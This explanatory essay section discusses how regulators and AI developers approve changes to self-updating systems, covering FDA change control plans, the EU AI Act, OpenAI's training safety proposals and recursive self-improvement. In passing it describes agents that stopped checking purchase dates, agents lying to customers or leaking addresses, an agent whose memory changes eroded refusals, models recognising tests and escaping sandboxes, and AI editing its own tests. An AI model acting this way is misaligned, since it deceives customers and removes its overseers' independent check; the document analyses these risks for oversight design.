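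### Approving changes to a medical device in advance

If a manufacturer changes a medical device in a way that could significantly affect its safety, it generally has to apply to the US Food and Drug Administration (FDA) again. This is awkward for software that improves by retraining on new data, so since December 2022 US law has let the FDA approve a "predetermined change control plan" together with the device. A change that follows the plan needs no new application.

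The FDA's *Marketing Submission Recommendations for a Predetermined Change Control Plan* (2024) asks for three things:

- a description of each planned change and of how the device should perform afterwards
- a protocol for making and testing the change, including the results it must achieve
- an assessment of the benefits and risks, and of how the manufacturer will limit the risks

The protocol should cover how the manufacturer collects data, retrains the software, tests it and delivers the update. The test data must not be used in training and should generally come from different sites. These are recommendations, so a manufacturer can propose another approach that meets the law. The FDA's 2025 version keeps the same three parts.

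Suppose a company develops software that flags collapsed lungs on X-rays and plans to retrain it for a new make of scanner. Retraining could make the software worse on images from the old make, so the plan requires it to find at least 92% of collapsed lungs on images from each make. The FDA authorises the software and the plan together.

A year later, the company retrains the software. The new version finds 95% of collapsed lungs on images from the new scanner but only 89% on images from the old one, so the company can't release it under the plan. The company retrains it again with more images from the old scanner, as the protocol allows, and the software now finds 94% on the new scanner's images and 93% on the old one's. The company can now release the update without asking the FDA. It records what it did and updates the labelling so that hospitals know what has changed.

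Next, the company wants the software to recommend treatments. A plan can't cover this, because changes made under it must keep the device within its intended use. The company would usually also need a new application to lower the required 92% to 88%, since the FDA expects to review most changes to the plan. This review is a legal version of gate integrity, the requirement that a system can't loosen the check on its own changes. If the company releases a version that violates the plan, the FDA can have the product seized or seek a court order.

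The rules also partly protect against a slow decline. Many new devices get clearance by showing they are equivalent to an existing one. If the existing device has a plan, the comparison must use the version from before any changes under the plan. A changed version can serve as the comparison only after the FDA has cleared it in a later application.

A plan can include changes that software makes automatically, even continuously or differently at each hospital, so a self-evolving device could in principle qualify. But the FDA recommends that plans contain only a limited number of specific changes that people can test. It also suggests setting clear limits on how much automatic updates can change the software.

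### The EU AI Act

The EU AI Act has a similar exemption for high-risk systems, such as those that screen job applicants or assess whether people should get credit. Before selling such a system, the provider must carry out a conformity assessment, which checks that the system meets the Act's requirements, such as those on accuracy and human oversight. The provider must repeat the assessment after a "substantial modification", which is either a change that the original assessment didn't plan for and that affects compliance, or a change to the system's intended purpose.

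When a system continues to learn after it goes on sale, its changes don't count as substantial modifications if the provider determined them in advance and described them in the technical documentation, along with the measures that will keep the system compliant. This is close to the FDA's approach on paper, but for most of the high-risk uses that the Act lists, the provider carries out the assessment itself, so no outsider has to agree beforehand that the planned changes are safe.

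The Act also requires providers of systems that continue to learn to eliminate or reduce "as far as possible" the risk that biased outputs influence the system's later inputs. Suppose a lender's agent learns from repayment records and wrongly turns down most applicants from one district. It then gets almost no records from that district that could correct the mistake. The lender could break this feedback loop by granting a few small loans to randomly chosen applicants whom the agent would have rejected. The duty targets the update rule and the feedback, which are the sources of risk according to the merely-dynamic claim, though people could disagree about what is "possible".

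These duties don't apply yet. An amending law that took effect in July 2026 postponed them to 2 December 2027 for uses such as hiring and credit, and to 2 August 2028 for AI in products that EU safety law already covers, such as lifts. The refund agent probably wouldn't count as high-risk even then, because customer service isn't on the list.

The developer of the model inside the agent has separate duties. Blockport's *OpenAI releases Frontier Governance Framework for enterprises* reports that OpenAI has committed, under the EU rules, to reconsider its safety reports on its most capable models at least every six months. It must revise them if further training changes a model's capabilities or new integrations increase the risk. According to OpenAI's *Frontier Governance Framework*, the company assesses the risks of models it has released and, in some cases, models it uses internally. A report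 on the model is unlikely to cover what one retailer's agent has stored in its memory.

### Changes that nobody can list

Suppose three refund agents can rewrite each other's instructions, write new tools and create more agents when they are busy. Nobody could list these changes in advance. If the group is open-ended in Sheth and colleagues' sense, this is true by definition.

Even a complete list might not be enough. If each of the three agents has ten approved changes, and any of them may or may not have happened yet, the number of possible versions of the group is

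$$2^{3\times 10}\approx 1.07\text{ billion}.$$

Testing each change separately would miss failures that need two changes at once, as with the two agents that both stopped checking purchase dates.

The company could set limits that hold whatever the agents learn, instead of listing changes. For example, a separate program that the agents can't edit might handle all payments and pay out at most $5,000 a day. The company would then know, without testing a billion versions, that the group can't lose more than that in a day. But this limit wouldn't stop the agents from lying to customers or giving away customers' addresses, and a limit on lying is much harder to build.

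The FDA would probably not accept a plan with only such limits, because it wants each change linked to a specific test. The EU's wording leaves more room, since an unplanned change is substantial only if it affects compliance or alters the intended purpose. But someone would have to check after each change whether it did either, which is the work the exemption is supposed to save. It is also unclear how precisely a provider must describe a change to have "determined" it in advance. An open-ended group could therefore fit the EU scheme only if fixed limits or automatic checks after each change could secure everything the Act requires of it.

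### Approval during training

Some AI developers now argue that they should have to justify continuing to train a model, as well as releasing it. OpenAI's *Towards safety cases for frontier AI training*, published on 28 September 2026, proposes requiring "structured safety documentation" before any frontier reinforcement-learning run continues. Ideally, this documentation would amount to a safety case, which *Clear, Compelling Arguments* (Feakins, Habli and Morgan, 2026) defines as a structured, defensible argument that a system is acceptably safe to deploy in a given context. OpenAI describes safety cases as something to work towards, so it isn't yet proposing to require full ones.

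The Indian Express' *How OpenAI plans to make training AI models safer* lists some of the measures. Developers would store records of agents' actions where they can't be altered, and use partly trained versions of a model to look for holes in the sandbox. They would also track whether models recognise that they are being tested, and block further progress if this recognition reaches set thresholds. A monitoring system would pause a run automatically if it detected serious misbehaviour.

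Testing the sandbox against partly trained versions makes sense, because a sandbox that contained last month's model may not contain this month's. But the guidelines cover only reinforcement learning, not what happens once a model is in use. They also leave open who outside the company would check the documentation. thezvi thinks fully implementing the guidelines would greatly improve on current practice, but isn't sure it would be enough.

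OpenAI's *Managing frontier AI risk* (November 2026) extends the idea to deployment. A model must pass one safety review before it moves from research to internal use and another before public release. These reviews work for a model that changes mainly between stages. A self-evolving agent can change a great deal within one stage, so the company would also need rules for when such changes trigger a review.

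### Where routine development ends

When a laboratory uses AI to build its next model, it has to decide which uses need special approval. Jackson, who directs AI security research at the Institute for Security and Technology, a US non-profit, asks in *Drawing the Line on Recursive Self-Improvement* where ordinary AI development ends and recursive self-improvement begins, and which set-ups need stricter safeguards. The institute's *Recursive Self Improvement Initiative* aims to write guidance with developers and researchers. It reports broad agreement that recursively self-improving systems need a new kind of oversight, "but no consensus on what that should look like".

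An approval might stop covering a changed system once people no longer control what gets built. *Recursive Self-Improvement and Automated AI Research and Development* (Sarma, Steratore and colleagues, 2026) notes that AI writes most of the new code at several leading laboratories, but that no disclosed system sets its own research agenda or designs its own successors. By this standard, current practice would be routine.

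Hyperdimensional's *Iron Makes Iron* argues that the law should prevent AI from controlling the development of its successors without real human oversight, but that rules shouldn't treat all use of AI to improve AI as dangerous. The author works at OpenAI, which has a stake in such rules, though the essay presents his personal views.

The weakness of this line is that people can gradually lose control while the formal arrangements stay the same. If AI systems write the code, run the tests and summarise the results, the person who signs the approval may have little basis for refusing.

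A laboratory could instead measure how much AI speeds up its progress. Hyperdimensional reports that Anthropic's safety policy has a threshold for "dramatically accelerated progress attributable to AI", and that Anthropic has disclosed it may soon reach that threshold. METR found that Anthropic was probably improving its models on well-specified tasks about twice as fast as before. Critics replied that the company's spending on computing power had grown even faster, which could explain the gains. Sarma and colleagues point out that laboratories don't systematically report how much improvement comes from ideas generated by AI, so outsiders can't easily tell who is right.

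A limit based on who controls each part of the update rule would be easier to check. If people control the tests, a laboratory still decides what to keep, even when its AI proposes a thousand training methods. Once the AI can also edit the tests or choose the next model, the laboratory has lost its independent check, whether or not progress has sped up. This would show up much sooner in access permissions than in a measure of progress.

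### What should need a new approval

A company can use different rules for different changes. It could have a person approve new weights for the refund agent, let an automatic procedure approve new memories, and forbid the agent from changing the payment limit. Each rule has a weakness.

Re-approving every change has the clearest advantage, because the approval always describes the running version. It suits large, infrequent changes. But if the agent saves one memory from each of 10,000 conversations a week, and each memory takes five minutes to review, the company needs about 21 full-time reviewers. They would probably start approving memories out of habit, and urgent repairs would have to wait in the same queue. Automated tests are faster, but somebody must decide whether they are reliable. In April 2025, The Decoder's *OpenAI updates risk framework to assess advanced AI capabilities* reported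 that OpenAI planned to use automated tests, supplemented by in-depth reviews, to keep up with frequent model updates.

Approving the update process, as the FDA does for a few planned changes, is the only practical choice for an agent that changes hundreds of times a day. But even a good process can still occasionally accept a bad change, and a process that worked for January's customers may not work for June's. The National Law Review's *When AI Runs Itself* argues that controls should combine continuous monitoring and external review instead of relying on one-time testing. An approval of the process could expire after a set number of accepted changes, or as soon as someone discovers a kind of failure that the process's tests can't detect.

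Limits on the kinds of change a system can make are easier to enforce, because checking whether an agent can write to a file is simpler than predicting what it will learn. A ban can also cover a whole direction of development. Business Today's *OpenAI warns of autonomous AI risks* quotes OpenAI as saying that nobody should pursue fully autonomous recursive self-improvement "unless and until it can be done safely". But a ban also blocks useful changes of the same kind, and the changes it permits can still do harm. Shao and colleagues' programming agent changed only its memory, which many owners would allow, and still became far less likely to refuse harmful requests.

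Limits on capability have a similar gap. According to Anews' *OpenAI proposes limits on superintelligence to preserve human control* (2026), OpenAI proposed in November that developers demonstrate sufficient safeguards before their models pass agreed thresholds. It wants to base these thresholds partly on perplexity, a measure of how well a model predicts text. InfoCom's *Η OpenAI προτείνει όρια και δικλίδες ασφαλείας για την υπερνοημοσύνη* (2026) reports that OpenAI's chief scientist, Jakub Pachocki, accepts that perplexity values are hard to compare between laboratories and don't reflect gains from step-by-step reasoning. Outsiders also can't verify the figures OpenAI has published.

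A further problem with self-evolving agents is that developers measure perplexity on the model, so the score stays the same when an agent changes only its memory, tools or workflow. Shao and colleagues' agent would have had the same perplexity before and after its refusal rate fell.
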